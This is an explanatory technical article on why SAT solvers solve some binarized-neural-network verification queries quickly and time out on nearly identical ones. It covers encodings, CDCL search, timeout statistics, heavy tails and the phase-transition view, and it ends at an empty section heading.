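# Why SAT solvers get stuck on some neural network properties and solve others quickly

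## How a neural network property becomes a question for a SAT solver

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove that the network never behaves in some unwanted way on any input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody thought to test. For most networks, such as the common ReLU type, a proof has to deal with arithmetic on real numbers. Binarized neural networks (BNNs) are an exception because their weights and the signals between their neurons take only two values. This reduces computation enough for them to run on phones and embedded devices, and it also makes it possible to write the whole network as a Boolean formula. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether the variables in a Boolean formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. It can therefore determine whether any input produces the unwanted behaviour.

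A SAT solver can answer one question about a neural network in minutes, then run past any reasonable time limit on another question about the same network that looks almost identical. To understand the possible causes, we first need to know what the solver receives as input and what it does with it.

### One neuron as a count

A BNN neuron takes signals that are each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight that is also +1 or −1, and adds up the products. It outputs +1 if the sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A product is +1 exactly when the signal and its weight agree, so all that matters is how many inputs agree with their weights. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, work through a neuron with five inputs:

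| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weight | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Agree? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The products add up to 1, so the neuron outputs +1. Counting leads to the same place. With five inputs the sum equals twice the number of agreements minus five, and three is the smallest number of agreements that keeps it from going negative. The neuron is therefore a threshold on a count: its output is true if at least three of the five inputs agree with their weights, and false otherwise. (In the original example the first input is a constant that every neuron receives. Here it can vary like the rest.)

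A cardinality constraint is a condition of the form "at least k of these n Boolean variables are true". It is "reified" when another variable indicates whether the condition holds, as the neuron's output does here. A BNN consists almost entirely of a large stack of reified cardinality constraints.

Trained networks do have some real-valued parameters: an offset for each neuron, and the constants of batch normalization, a rescaling step fitted during training. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to absorb them into the threshold. The sum of products is a whole number, so comparing it with a suitably rounded threshold gives the same result. One of their examples is a neuron with two inputs, a and b, weights +1 and −1, and five real-valued parameters, including an offset of −0.5 and a scale of 0.12. After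 rounding, the neuron computes "a is true or b is false".

SAT solvers expect their input in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause is an "or" of variables or negated variables. For the five-input neuron, write a₁ to a₅ for the five agreements and y for the output. No new variables are necessary for the agreements, because aᵢ is simply the input variable itself if the weight is +1 and its negation if the weight is −1. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 all agree, the output has to be true, and the clause for that is

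¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ ∨ ¬a₃ ∨ y

There are ten ways to choose three inputs out of five, hence ten clauses that force the output true. In the other direction, if three inputs disagree then at most two can agree, and the output has to be false:

a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ a₃ ∨ ¬y

That makes another ten. An assignment makes all twenty clauses true exactly when y has the value that the neuron would compute.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the rule for a neuron with n inputs and a threshold of k: any k true inputs force the output true, and any n − k + 1 false inputs force it false. Writing a clause for every combination quickly becomes infeasible. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. In practice, encodings add variables that keep a running count, or the solver handles the count natively.

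### From neurons to a query

The network formula consists of the clauses for all the neurons, with the output variables of one layer serving as input variables in the next. Once the input bits have values, the clauses force every other variable, layer by layer, up to the output. The network formula on its own therefore has exactly one satisfying assignment for each possible input, and finding one is trivial because any input will do.

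Adding the property makes the problem difficult. A verifier adds the negation of what they hope to prove, which describes the unwanted behaviour, and the solver then has to search for an input that the network maps to that behaviour. A query consists of one network, one property and one set of allowed inputs.

Cheng and colleagues studied whether two classes can both score highly on the same image. A traffic-sign classifier would be unsafe in a car if it were equally confident that one image showed a priority-road sign and a stop sign. Output neurons in a BNN skip the final threshold and output the count itself, so with 500 neurons in the last hidden layer, each class gets a score between 0 and 500. The unwanted behaviour occurs when both scores reach some level, say 300. Encoding this adds two cardinality constraints over the same 500 signals, each with its own weights. Moving the level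 from 300 to 200 changes only these two constraints, not the formula for the network.

Cheng and colleagues built such queries the way engineers would to check a chip. They turned each neuron into a circuit module, wired the modules together and attached another module for the property. This produced a "miter", a circuit whose single output should be 0 for every input. Standard logic-synthesis tools then translated the circuit into CNF.

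The other property that matters here is robustness, which means that no small change to an image with a known correct label can make the network give a different label. The query of Narodytska and colleagues has four conditions: no pixel changes by more than a limit ε, the changed image is still a valid image, the network formula holds, and the output label differs from the correct one. Yang and colleagues use a version for binary inputs in which at most ε bits may flip, again a condition on a count.

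The two properties cover very different numbers of images. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, allowing up to three flipped bits leaves about 80 million candidate images, few enough that a computer could run the network on every one. A two-class query on the same network covers all 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, nearly all of which look like static.

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns an assignment that includes the input bits, and anyone can run the network on them to confirm the unwanted behaviour. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no allowed input causes that behaviour, which proves the property. Because the encoding is exact, both conclusions also hold for the network, but only for the query as posed. A proof of robustness for one image at ε = 3 doesn't establish robustness at ε = 4 or for another image. The input found by a satisfiable two-class query may be a pattern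 that no camera would ever record. If the solver reaches its time limit without an answer, the property may be true or false.

### How the solver searches

Current solvers such as CaDiCaL and Glucose, in the description that *G-RRM* (2026) gives of them, combine guessing with deduction in a procedure called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, demonstrate it on a formula with ten variables and eight clauses:

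1. ¬x₁ ∨ x₂
2. ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄
3. ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₅
4. ¬x₄ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₆
5. ¬x₇ ∨ x₈
6. ¬x₈ ∨ ¬x₉
7. x₉ ∨ ¬x₁₀
8. x₃ ∨ ¬x₈ ∨ x₁₀

*Decide.* Nothing follows from the clauses alone, so the solver picks a variable and a value, here x₁ = true.

The solver then *propagates* its first decision. Clause 1 can now be true only if x₂ = true, and clause 3 then forces x₅ = false. No other clause forces a value, so the solver makes a second decision, x₃ = false. Clause 2 then forces x₄ = true, and clause 4 forces x₆ = true. The third decision is x₇ = true, after which clause 5 forces x₈ = true and clause 6 forces x₉ = false.

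*Conflict.* Clause 7 now requires x₁₀ to be false, while clause 8 requires it to be true.

*Learn.* A plain backtracking search would undo the last decision and carry on. A CDCL solver first works out which assignments were to blame. Clauses 7 and 8 disagree only about x₁₀, so whatever value x₁₀ has, the rest of one of them must hold. Merging them gives x₃ ∨ ¬x₈ ∨ x₉. Merging that with clause 6 removes x₉ and leaves

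x₃ ∨ ¬x₈

This merging step is the resolution rule. The new clause follows from the original eight, so adding it does not change which assignments satisfy the formula. Of the 1,024 possible assignments, 256 have x₃ = false and x₈ = true. The original clauses already ruled out all of these implicitly. The new clause rules them out explicitly, so the solver can detect the conflict immediately.

The solver jumps back to the earliest point at which the learned clause would have forced a variable's value, just after the decision on x₃. There the learned clause forces x₈ to be false, and clause 5 then forces x₇ to be false. The solver next decides x₉ = false, which forces x₁₀ = false. All eight clauses are now true, so the formula is satisfiable.

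In this run the jump undoes a single decision. If the solver had decided x₃ first and x₁ second, the same conflict would produce the same clause. Since x₁ does not occur in that clause, the solver would jump back over the decision on x₁, which played no part in the conflict. On formulas with many thousands of variables, such jumps can skip a lot of useless search.

From time to time the solver restarts, dropping all its current decisions to escape a bad run of early choices. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, point out that it keeps the learned clauses. The next attempt starts with these extra clauses and usually makes different decisions, because solvers rank variables by scores that they update after conflicts. Solvers also delete learned clauses that look useless, because propagation slows as the list grows.

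The time a query takes depends on how many conflicts the solver encounters and how long each one takes to process. The number of conflicts depends on which variables the solver picks, which clauses it learns from the conflicts, and which satisfying assignments or proofs of unsatisfiability exist.

### Why the two answers cost different work

The clauses a ∨ b, a ∨ ¬b, ¬a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ ¬b form a small unsatisfiable formula, because each one excludes one of the four possible assignments to a and b. If the solver first decides a = false, the first clause requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false. From this conflict the solver learns the clause "a". It then undoes the decision and sets a = true, as the learned clause requires. Now the third and fourth clauses conflict over b. No decision is left to undo, so the solver concludes that the formula is unsatisfiable.

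A solver can finish a satisfiable query as soon as it finds one satisfying input, and with lucky decisions it may do so without any conflicts. For an unsatisfiable query, it has to exclude every possible assignment, however lucky its decisions are. A network with hundreds of input bits has too many assignments to exclude one at a time, but each learned clause rules out a whole block of them, and the solver finishes when the blocks cover every assignment. The learned clauses and the steps that led to them then form a resolution proof, as Krüger and colleagues note. If the shortest such proof is long, any ordinary CDCL solver will be slow on that query, whichever decisions it makes.

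The same asymmetry applies to checking the answer. In a benchmark of 960 robustness queries, Yang and colleagues checked proofs only for the 125 unsatisfiable ones, since certifying a satisfiable answer is straightforward. For the unsatisfiable ones, the solver had to output a proof that a separate, formally verified program could check. While building the checking pipeline, they found a bug in their own solver that had caused incorrect deductions from neuron constraints.

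Satisfiable queries can also be hard. If only a handful of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs show the unwanted behaviour, the solver may have to rule out nearly all the others before it finds one.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Cheng and colleagues prove that BNN verification is NP-complete. The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, because one can run the network on a given input and see whether the unwanted behaviour occurs. It is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP, which they prove by showing how to turn any 3-SAT problem (a CNF formula with three literals per clause, a literal being a variable or its negation) into a question about a BNN.

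The construction is short. The network has one input per variable and a single layer with one neuron per clause, and it is set up so that a neuron outputs +1 exactly when its clause is false. Take the clause x₃ ∨ ¬x₅ ∨ x₆. Its neuron computes

−x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − h − 1

where h is a helper input that the property will hold at +1. If the clause is false, then x₃ = −1, x₅ = +1 and x₆ = −1, the first three terms add up to 3, and the total is +1. If even one literal is true, the first three terms add up to at most 1, the total is at most −1, and the neuron outputs −1. The "unwanted behaviour" is then that h is +1 and every neuron outputs −1. An input with this behaviour exists exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. (The published proof writes "implies" where this "and" should be. As printed, any input with h = −1 would qualify, and the argument would fail.)

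A fast method for every BNN query would therefore also be a fast method for every problem in NP, and few computer scientists expect that such a method exists. But NP-completeness is a property of the whole family of queries, so it doesn't explain why a particular query is slow or show that a typical one is hard. The proof uses networks whose weights are copied from the clauses of an arbitrary formula. A network that recognises traffic signs gets its weights from training instead, and the proof doesn't establish whether such a network contains hard formulas.

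NP-completeness also cannot explain why a solver might finish one query and get stuck on a nearly identical one. For example, two of the two-class queries that Cheng and colleagues posed about one traffic-sign network have the same 2,352 input bits, the same three hidden layers of 500 neurons and the same weights. They differ only in the score threshold that the two classes must reach, so NP-completeness applies equally to both. If one finishes in minutes and the other does not finish, the cause must be something that changes with the threshold or from one solver run to the next.

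## What the experiments show about uneven solve times

Cheng and colleagues posed five two-class queries about a traffic-sign network called Traffic 2, including the two that differ only in their score threshold. They posed four similar queries about MNIST 1, a smaller network for handwritten digits with 784 input bits and three hidden layers of 100 neurons. They ran CryptoMiniSat 5 with 16 threads on a cloud machine with 250 GB of memory and limited each query to 90 minutes. They tried each query with a plain encoding and with a "factored" one, in which neurons share the common parts of their counts.

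| Network | Threshold | Answer | Plain | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 18% | satisfiable | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| MNIST 1 | 30% | satisfiable | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| MNIST 1 | 60% | satisfiable | timeout | 10 min 50 s |
| MNIST 1 | 90% | unsatisfiable | 2 min 5 s | 1 min 0 s |
| Traffic 2 | 18% | satisfiable | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
| Traffic 2 | 30% | satisfiable | 10 min 47 s | 4 min 52 s |
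| Traffic 2 | 40% | satisfiable | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Traffic 2 | 60% | unknown | timeout | timeout |
| Traffic 2 | 95% | unsatisfiable | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |

On Traffic 2, raising the threshold from 18% to 40% has almost no effect on solve time. In the plain encoding, the three solve times are within 21 seconds of each other. At 60%, the solver ran for 90 minutes without an answer, at least 18 times as long as it needed for any of the three lower thresholds in the factored encoding. At 95%, it finished again and proved that no such input exists. The hardest query on both Traffic 2 and MNIST 1 is therefore at a middle threshold, not the highest one.

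Cheng and colleagues wrote that solvers like CryptoMiniSat "might get trapped in some very hard-to-prove properties", and they suspected that the 60% threshold on Traffic 2 is close to the point where the answer changes. "Hard to prove" doesn't describe the slow query on MNIST 1, because an input with both scores at 60% exists, so the solver had to find an example rather than a proof. It took almost 11 minutes to find one in the factored encoding and failed to find one in 90 minutes in the plain encoding.

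On a third network, with three layers of 1,000 neurons, the plain encoding ran out of memory, but the factored encoding solved four satisfiable queries in nearly the same time, between 9 min 28 s and 9 min 44 s, even though their thresholds ranged from 12% to 40%. Perhaps much of each run went into work that has little to do with the threshold, such as reading and simplifying a very large formula. The published times don't separate this work from the search. If it took up most of the time on these easy queries, the search itself was very short, and the gap between them and the 60% query is even wider than the table suggests.

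### One image out of forty

Solve times can be just as uneven when the network and the property stay the same and only the image changes. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard built MiniSatCS, a solver that works on cardinality constraints directly instead of translating them into clauses. In one test, they ran one robustness query on each of 40 randomly chosen test images, using a digit network they had trained with a mild penalty on large neuron thresholds. Every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the time limit was one hour.

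The mean solve time was 32.776 seconds and the longest was 1,287.739 seconds. These two numbers are enough to work out what happened to the other 39 images:

- All 40 together: 40 × 32.776 = 1,311.04 seconds
- Without the slowest: 1,311.04 − 1,287.739 = 23.301 seconds
- Average of the other 39: 23.301 / 39 ≈ 0.6 seconds

One image used up about 98% of the total time. The other 39 took 23 seconds in total, so no image took close to the mean of 33 seconds. If the random sample had missed the slow image, the mean would have been 0.6 seconds, and the network would have seemed easy to verify.

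### Which answers take longer

The published timings don't show that slow queries are mostly unsatisfiable, even though a solver has to rule out every assignment when a query is unsatisfiable. However, the timings are hard to compare.

Narodytska and colleagues posed robustness queries for 200 images from each of three datasets: ordinary MNIST digits, digits rotated by a random angle, and digits on top of a patch from a black-and-white picture. They trained networks of the same design on each dataset, used the SAT solver Glucose and allowed 300 seconds per image. Subtracting the solved queries from 200 gives the number of timeouts for each limit ε on how far a pixel may change:

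| Dataset | Average clauses | Timeouts, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 5 million | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| Rotated digits | about 7 million | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Picture background | about 3 million | 9 | 93 | 96 |

Formula size predicted difficulty poorly in these experiments. At ε = 3 and ε = 5, the dataset with the smallest formulas had by far the most timeouts, and the one with the largest formulas had the fewest. Allowing bigger changes made timeouts rarer on the first two datasets but about ten times as common on the third.

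Narodytska and colleagues counted the images they had proved robust only for the picture-background dataset. From these counts one can recover the other answers:

| ε | Unsatisfiable (robust) | Satisfiable | Timeout | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 | 18.3 s |
| 3 | 20 | 87 | 93 | 43.8 s |
| 5 | 3 | 101 | 96 | 48.8 s |

The average solve time was lowest where most of the answers were proofs. But the times are not split by answer, and ε changes from row to row, so the averages don't show that proofs were quicker to find than adversarial images. The search method also complicates the comparison. It first tried changing only the half of the pixels that mattered most to the network's decision, then all the pixels if that failed, so a robust image always needed two searches while a non-robust one often needed only one.

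Solve times do differ by answer for a different kind of verifier. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) extended Marabou, a program that combines case splits with linear arithmetic and can therefore handle networks that are only partly binarized. They ran 300 robustness queries on a network that classifies pictures of clothes, with a limit of 7,200 seconds.

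| Outcome | Queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | 65 | 1,317.52 s |
| Unsatisfiable | 138 | 9.16 s |
| Timeout | 97 | more than 7,200 s |

Among the queries Marabou solved, the satisfiable ones took 144 times as long on average as the unsatisfiable ones. Amir and colleagues concluded that Marabou's search for satisfying inputs needed improvement. The ratio doesn't apply to CryptoMiniSat or Glucose, because Marabou is not a plain SAT solver.

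Even this split depends on the 97 queries without an answer. If one of them is unsatisfiable, the average for unsatisfiable queries rises from 9 seconds to at least 61. A single slow query may already have raised one of the averages among the solved queries. For four of the six perturbation sizes that Amir and colleagues tested, the unsatisfiable queries averaged about 5 seconds. For the largest size, they averaged almost 27 seconds over 20 queries, and a single query of about 440 seconds would account for the difference.

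Solvers can also get through a whole benchmark without timing out. In the most recent of these comparisons, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, ran MiniSatCS and their own solver on the full benchmark of 960 robustness queries. Both solvers answered every query within the limits of 500 seconds and 4 GB of memory. But none of the 960 is a two-class query over all possible inputs, so we can't tell from this result whether either solver could answer the 60% query on Traffic 2.

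### What timeouts do to the averages

A timeout at 90 minutes shows only that the solve time is longer than 90 minutes. It could be 91 minutes or many years. Statisticians call such an observation "censored". The same problem arises in a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive. Their survival times are unknown, but leaving these patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Likewise, leaving out timeouts makes a solver look faster than it is, because it removes the slowest runs.

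There are several ways to summarise a set of times that includes timeouts. One can average only the solved queries, or count each timeout as if the solver had finished exactly at the limit. The PAR-2 score, which solver competitions commonly use, counts each timeout as twice the limit ("PAR" is short for penalised average run time). One can also take the median, the middle value when the times are in order. For the five factored queries on Traffic 2, these choices give very different numbers:

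| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 4 min 52 s |
| Mean of the four solved queries | 13 min 37 s |
| Mean with the timeout counted as 90 minutes | 28 min 54 s |
| PAR-2 | 46 min 54 s |

Averaging only the solved queries can rank two methods in the wrong order. On MNIST 1, the factored encoding was faster on all four queries, but its mean over solved queries is 3 min 25 s, against 2 min 14 s for the plain encoding. The plain encoding has the lower mean because it failed on the hardest query, which was therefore left out of its average.

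The same thing happens in the results of Narodytska and colleagues, who give average times over solved queries only. On ordinary MNIST images at ε = 1, they compared Glucose with SCIP, a solver for integer linear programs:

| | Glucose | SCIP |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, out of 200 | 180 | 130 |
| Mean over solved queries | 77.3 s | 31.5 s |
| Mean with timeouts counted as 300 s | 99.6 s | 125.5 s |
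| PAR-2 | 129.6 s | 230.5 s |

SCIP looks more than twice as fast only when timeouts are excluded. Narodytska and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how many queries each method solved, and they also plotted that count against time. The curve doesn't require an assumed solve time for queries that timed out, because it ends at the time limit.

Counting timeouts at the time limit also has a weakness, because the mean then depends on the limit chosen. For one of their smaller MNIST networks, Jia and Rinard report a median of 0.105 seconds, a mean of 186.935 seconds and a timeout rate of 5%, or two of 40 images. Counted at 3,600 seconds each, those two images contribute 180 of the mean's 187 seconds. If the limit had been two hours and both had still timed out, the mean would have been about 367 seconds. The PAR-2 score at the original limit is the same, because it in effect assumes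 that both runs would have finished after exactly two hours.

The median is stable because it doesn't depend on how slow the slowest queries are, but those queries still matter to a user who needs proofs for every image. In the same example, half of the 40 images took about a tenth of a second or less, and two took more than an hour. The median also becomes censored once more than half the queries time out. On one of Jia and Rinard's larger networks, 27 of 40 images timed out, so the median in their table is 3,600 seconds, the time limit.

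### Heavy tails

Researchers often describe uneven solve times as "heavy-tailed". The term has a precise meaning, and it says more than that a few runs take much longer than the rest. Write T for the run time and Pr(T > t) for the probability that a run lasts longer than t. The distribution has a heavy tail if, for large t, this probability falls like a power of t:

Pr(T > t) ≈ C / t^α

Here C and α are positive constants, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. (Some authors use a wider definition. In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), a tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, and power laws are one kind.)

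If every run takes at least one minute and Pr(T > t) = 1/t, so that α = 1, then one run in 10 lasts longer than 10 minutes and one in 100 lasts longer than 100 minutes. If a solver instead has an even chance of finishing in each minute, no matter how long it has already run, only one run in 1,024 lasts longer than 10 minutes and about one in 10³⁰ lasts longer than 100 minutes. In practice, this second solver would never reach a 90-minute timeout.

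The value of α also decides whether the solver has a meaningful average run time. The mean of T equals the area under the curve of Pr(T > t). In the example with α = 1, the area up to a time limit of L minutes is

1 + ln L

and this grows without bound as L increases. A limit of 90 minutes gives a mean of about 5.5 minutes, and a limit of 900 minutes gives about 7.8. There is no true value for these averages to approach. The mean is infinite whenever α is at most 1. If α is larger than 1 the mean is finite, but up to α = 2 the variance is still infinite, so averages over different samples can disagree badly.

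Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, argued that distributions with an infinite mean and variance best describe how long combinatorial search takes. This is an idealisation, because a Boolean formula has finitely many assignments. A complete solver therefore finishes eventually, and its true mean run time is finite. The power law describes the run times that anyone could observe, over which the average behaves as if it had no limit. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, later studied the run times of backtracking search on satisfiability problems in particular.

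### Many seeds or many queries

A solver's run times can vary because it makes different random choices or because the queries are different, and these two reasons are easy to confuse. If someone runs the solver on one query with many seeds, the times vary only for the first reason, but if they run it once on each of many queries, the times vary for both.

The classic heavy-tail claim is about how run times on the same formula vary with the random seed. According to *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024), Gomes and Selman ran randomised backtracking solvers, of an older type than CDCL, on satisfiable formulas with different seeds. The run times on a given formula were heavy-tailed, meaning that a slow run was quite likely, but so was a fast run with another seed. The tables for neural networks compare run times across queries instead.

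The slow image among Jia and Rinard's 40, for example, may be hard for MiniSatCS and take about 20 minutes with any seed. Or all 40 images may be equally hard, with every run having a one-in-40 chance of taking 20 minutes. In that case, a batch of 40 runs would contain at least one slow image about 64% of the time, and the mean and maximum could be exactly as published. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the slow image again with new seeds. It would stay slow if the image is hard, and it would almost certainly finish in under a second if the first run was unlucky.

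A heavy tail across queries doesn't even require one for any single query. Suppose that each query has a well-behaved exponential distribution across seeds, Pr(T > t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which runs finish and depends on the query. Suppose also that λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 per minute over the set of queries. With one run on each query, the fraction of runs that last longer than t minutes is then, on average,

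(1 − e^(−t)) / t

For large t, this probability is almost exactly 1/t, which is a heavy tail with α = 1 and an infinite mean. But running any one of these queries a thousand times would show no heavy tail. The very long runs come from the few queries with a very small λ.

Finding the shape of a tail takes a lot of data because the shape depends on the rarest runs. With α = 1, only about one run in 1,000 lasts a thousand times as long as the shortest, and a time limit may cut that run off. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) used 80 years of processor time on local-search solvers, which start from a random assignment and keep flipping variables. The evidence favoured a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail but a finite mean, though even with that much data the paper offered this only as a conjecture. For another local-search solver, probSAT, *The Potential of Restarts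 for ProbSAT* found that a Weibull distribution fitted more of the observed run times than a lognormal. Both papers study local search rather than CDCL, but CDCL solvers pose the same statistical problem.

The neural network experiments provide far less data than this for any one query. Cheng and colleagues list one time for each query and encoding. Jia and Rinard say their data come from a single evaluation run, and MiniSatCS chooses truth values at random when it makes decisions, so another run could have produced different times. Narodytska and colleagues and Amir and colleagues give averages over images, which mix the effects of the query and of chance. These tables are good evidence that solve times differ enormously between similar queries, but they can't establish that any particular query has a heavy tail, or even that a query that timed out would time out again.

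The closest thing to a repeated run is the pair of encodings in Cheng and colleagues' table. The solver received two different formulas for each query, and on both networks the 60% query was the slowest in both encodings. If the slowest query in each column were a matter of chance, with every query equally likely, the two columns would agree on both networks only one time in 20. This makes pure bad luck less likely, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only nine queries and changing the encoding is not the same as changing the random seed.

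## The view that the property lies near the point where the answer flips

Cheng and colleagues think the 60% query, which their solver couldn't finish, is so difficult because its threshold of 300 is close to the "border" where the answer flips from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. Raising the score threshold on Traffic 2 can only remove images from the set that qualifies, because an image whose two scores both reach some level also reaches every lower level. Every image qualifies at a threshold of 0, and none does at 500 unless the two classes have identical weights. The answer therefore flips exactly once between 0 and 500.

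On this view, solving time depends on how soon the solver detects a bad decision. Far below the flip point, so many inputs satisfy the constraints that the solver can extend almost any set of early decisions to one of them. Far above it, the constraints are so tight that a few decisions already cause a conflict. Near the flip point, few or no inputs satisfy the constraints, but the constraints are loose enough that the solver can make many decisions before it reaches a conflict. If reaching a conflict takes 10 two-way decisions, there are about a thousand combinations to rule out, and if it takes 40, there are about a trillion. Learned clauses reduce both numbers, but the solver gets them only from conflicts, which come late near the flip point.

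### A rough calculation for the two-class queries

Suppose that the two classes' weights for the 500 signals of the last hidden layer differ at half of the positions, as random weights would. Where the weights are the same, a signal agrees with both classes or with neither. Where they differ, it agrees with exactly one. The two scores then add up to at most 2 × 250 + 250 = 750, so the lower one is at most 375, or 75%. If the weights differ at d positions, the general limit is

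lower score ≤ 500 − d/2

With d = 250, counting alone excludes the 95% threshold, whatever the earlier layers do.

At the other extreme, low thresholds are easy to reach. If the 500 signals were independent coin flips, each score would average 250 with a standard deviation of about 11, and more than 99.999% of signal patterns would reach 200 in both classes. Almost every pattern would then satisfy the 18%, 30% and 40% queries, which would explain why they took about the same time. Only about one pattern in 75 billion would reach a threshold of 300 in both classes.

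MNIST 1 fits less well. It has only 100 signals in the last hidden layer, and under the same assumptions, about one pattern in 1,300 would score at least 60 in both classes. An example should be easy to find, yet this was the slowest query on that network. The real share could be far smaller, though, because the signals in a trained network do not behave like coin flips and training pushes the scores of different classes apart.

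### Random 3-SAT

The idea that problems are hardest near such a border comes from experiments on random problems. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) found that the hard cases of several search problems, including graph colouring, cluster around a critical value of some parameter. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) studied the effect in random 3-SAT, where each clause contains three different variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. The parameter there is the ratio of clauses to variables.

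Each clause excludes one eighth of all assignments. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has, on average,

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

satisfying assignments. For 100 variables this gives:

| Clauses | Ratio | Average number of satisfying assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 427 | 4.27 | 220,000 |
| 519 | 5.19 | 1 |
| 800 | 8 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque solved such formulas with a backtracking procedure that predates clause learning. It needed little work at low ratios and at high ones. The work peaked at a ratio of about 4.3, where about half of the formulas were satisfiable. This is the "easy-hard-easy" curve. For very large formulas the flip occurs near 4.27, and the change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable gets sharper as the number of variables grows. ("Easy" is relative on the right-hand side, since proofs for large random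 formulas are still long there.)

The average number of solutions in the table is still 220,000 at the flip point, even though roughly half of the formulas have none, because a minority have a great many. But 220,000 is tiny compared with the 10³⁰ assignments a solver could try, so solutions are still rare in the space it has to search.

### Does this carry over to a trained network?

The value 4.27 applies only to random formulas with three literals per clause, so it can't locate the flip point of a BNN. The network must have a flip point, and solve times might still peak there as they do for random formulas, but they don't have to. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque plotted medians over many random formulas, whereas Traffic 2 is a single formula with a lot of structure, and the threshold affects only a small part of it.

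Solutions also don't have to become rare as the threshold approaches the flip. Traffic 2 has 2,352 input bits but only 500 signals in its last hidden layer, so each pattern of signals that occurs comes from at least 2¹⁸⁵² images on average. Images with the same pattern get the same two scores, so they all stop being solutions at the same threshold. The last satisfiable threshold could therefore still have an enormous number of solutions, even if the next one has none.

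The timings of Cheng and colleagues also locate the flip points only roughly. On Traffic 2 the answer is satisfiable at 200 and unsatisfiable at 475, so the flip could be right next to 300 or more than 170 steps above it. On MNIST 1 the flip is somewhere between 60% and 90%. If the highest satisfiable threshold were 85%, the 90% query would be much closer to the flip than the 60% query, yet the solver finished the 90% query much sooner. A few more runs at thresholds in between could have narrowed these ranges.

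### SAT formulas built into networks

One can also test verifiers on networks with SAT formulas built in, as in the proof that BNN verification is NP-complete. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, did this for part of NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of neural network code in C. They used ReLU networks, in which a neuron outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), with inputs between 0 and 1. To restrict an input to exactly 0 or 1, they required

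x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

For x up to one half the ReLU term is zero, so x must be 0. For larger x the left side equals 1 − x, so x must be 1. Each clause again becomes one neuron. For x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ it computes

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 exactly when all the clauses are true.

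The benchmark has 96 of these networks, with 5 to 144 variables and one to six clauses per variable. That range includes 4.27, but the formulas are not random 3-SAT. For a satisfiable formula, Manino and colleagues chose an assignment first and then generated random clauses that it satisfies. For an unsatisfiable one, they started from the contradiction "x and not x" and repeatedly replaced a clause c with the pair c ∨ y and c ∨ ¬y, which together are equivalent to c. Both answers therefore occur at every ratio, so there is no ratio at which the answer flips.

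ESBMC, a verifier for C programs that gave no wrong answers on the benchmark, solved 16 of the 96 networks within 900 seconds of processor time each. It solved all 12 networks with five variables and four of those with eight. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so the ratio probably had little effect there. Unsatisfiable formulas took considerably longer than satisfiable ones. CBMC, another C verifier, gave 41 correct answers and 24 incorrect ones. Both programs must handle floating-point arithmetic in C code, so their failures are poor evidence of how a SAT solver would perform on the original formulas.

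Two other parts of the benchmark come closer to testing the flip-point explanation. In each, every network has six properties that differ only in a threshold, three of them true and three false. One part uses networks whose output can't change faster than their input. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 properties there, and only one of the 16 was at either of the two thresholds closest to the flip. If the solved properties had been spread evenly across the thresholds, about five would have been there. The other part uses networks that approximate a polynomial. Manino and colleagues knew the largest error exactly because they had run each network on every 32-bit input in its range. They expected difficulty to peak around the flip but found no peak. Instead, false properties seemed easier than true ones. But ESBMC solved only six of these 96 properties, which is too few to show how difficulty varies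 with the threshold.

### Measurements around the critical radius

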